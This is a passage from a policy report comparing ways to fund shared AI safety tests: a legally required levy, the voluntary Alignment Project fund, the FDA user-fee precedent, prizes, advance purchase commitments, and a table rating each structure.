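One proposal is a levy that would legally require every large developer to pay into a fund for shared safety tests, so none could wait for its competitors to pay. A body outside the developers' control would decide how to spend the money. If six companies split the cost of the precise agent test equally, each would owe roughly $90,000 to $220,000.

The closest existing arrangement is the Alignment Project, a research fund launched in 2025 with voluntary contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed, as Cummings reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (2026). Research Connect's *AI Security Institute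 Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* also lists Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute as backers.

The fund pays for research on making AI behave as intended, not for shared tests. But it is good evidence that rival companies will pool money, and OpenAI's contribution alone would cover several precise agent tests. The main reason to prefer a compulsory levy is that companies can stop contributing to a voluntary fund whenever they like.

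Drug companies have had a similar arrangement with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, paying fees that help fund its reviews of new drugs. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it can't simply buy a favourable decision. The money let the agency hire more reviewers, and decisions became much faster.

The fees have still given companies some influence. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviews. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data, but it is reasonable to worry that negotiated deadlines could weaken reviews, even if no company ever asked for a particular verdict.

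For the first ten years, the agency also couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI levy could easily repeat that mistake by paying only for tests before release, even though many of the untested harms appear only after months of use. The law would have to allow spending on studies of real users, and it should fix the rate for long enough that the testing body doesn't have to bargain with developers every few years.

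A levy could suit all four areas because the fund wouldn't depend on what any sponsor or customer wanted. It could also meet all of Adan and colleagues' conditions, but only if its rules reserved money and decisions for participants outside the leading institutes. Otherwise, a body in Washington or London could collect the money, choose which harms to test for and send the annotation work to Kenya.

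### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

Another proposal for shared safety testing is a prize for the first team to meet a published target. For example, a funder could reward a judge model that agrees with Hausa-speaking annotators as often as the annotators agree with each other, measured on replies the team has never seen. The funder doesn't need to guess which team will succeed, and it pays nothing if they all fail.

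An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a long agent test would cost $500,000 to build and $50,000 to run on each model. If several governments together promised to buy 20 runs at $75,000 each, the supplier would receive $1.5 million and cover its costs. If they promised to buy only ten, the supplier would be $250,000 short.

Both methods need a target that someone can check, so they suit judge models and software for long agent runs better than open-ended studies of users. No one can write a precise target for a harm that nobody has thought of. A supplier may also deliver a poor test that technically meets the contract, much as developers sometimes game benchmarks.

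Prizes favour teams that can afford to work unpaid and risk losing. A purchase commitment is better for maintaining a test, because the buyer can spread the test runs over several years and require new questions each time. But the funder sets the target in either case, so local groups would have control only if they helped write it.

### How the structures compare

The table rates existing structures as they usually work and proposed ones as they would probably work. "Control" means control by participants outside the organisation that leads or pays for the test, and "continuity" means steady money and access over several years.

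| Structure | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Areas it suits best | How it fails | Control | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees and sponsorship | Companies | Working group, by consensus | Agents, possibly conversations | Sponsors leave or neglect unprofitable harms | Some say in design, little over resources | Moderate |
| Government grants | Taxpayers | Researchers propose, government selects | Real use, agents | Money ends before slow harms appear | Moderate | Poor |
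| Government tenders | Taxpayers | Government | Agents, real use | Tests follow the mandate and may stay private | Poor | Moderate |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and donors | Researchers propose, funder selects | Languages, real use | No money for updates | Good during the grant | Poor |
| Audits | Developers | Law, developer and auditor | Agents | Developers pick lenient auditors | Poor | Good where the law requires them |
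| Levy (proposal) | Developers, by law | Independent body | All four | Developers bargain over the body's goals | Depends on its rules | Good |
| Prizes and purchase commitments (proposal) | Governments, foundations or companies | Whoever sets the target | Languages, agents | Suppliers meet a badly chosen target | Poor unless participants help set the target | Poor for prizes, better for purchases |
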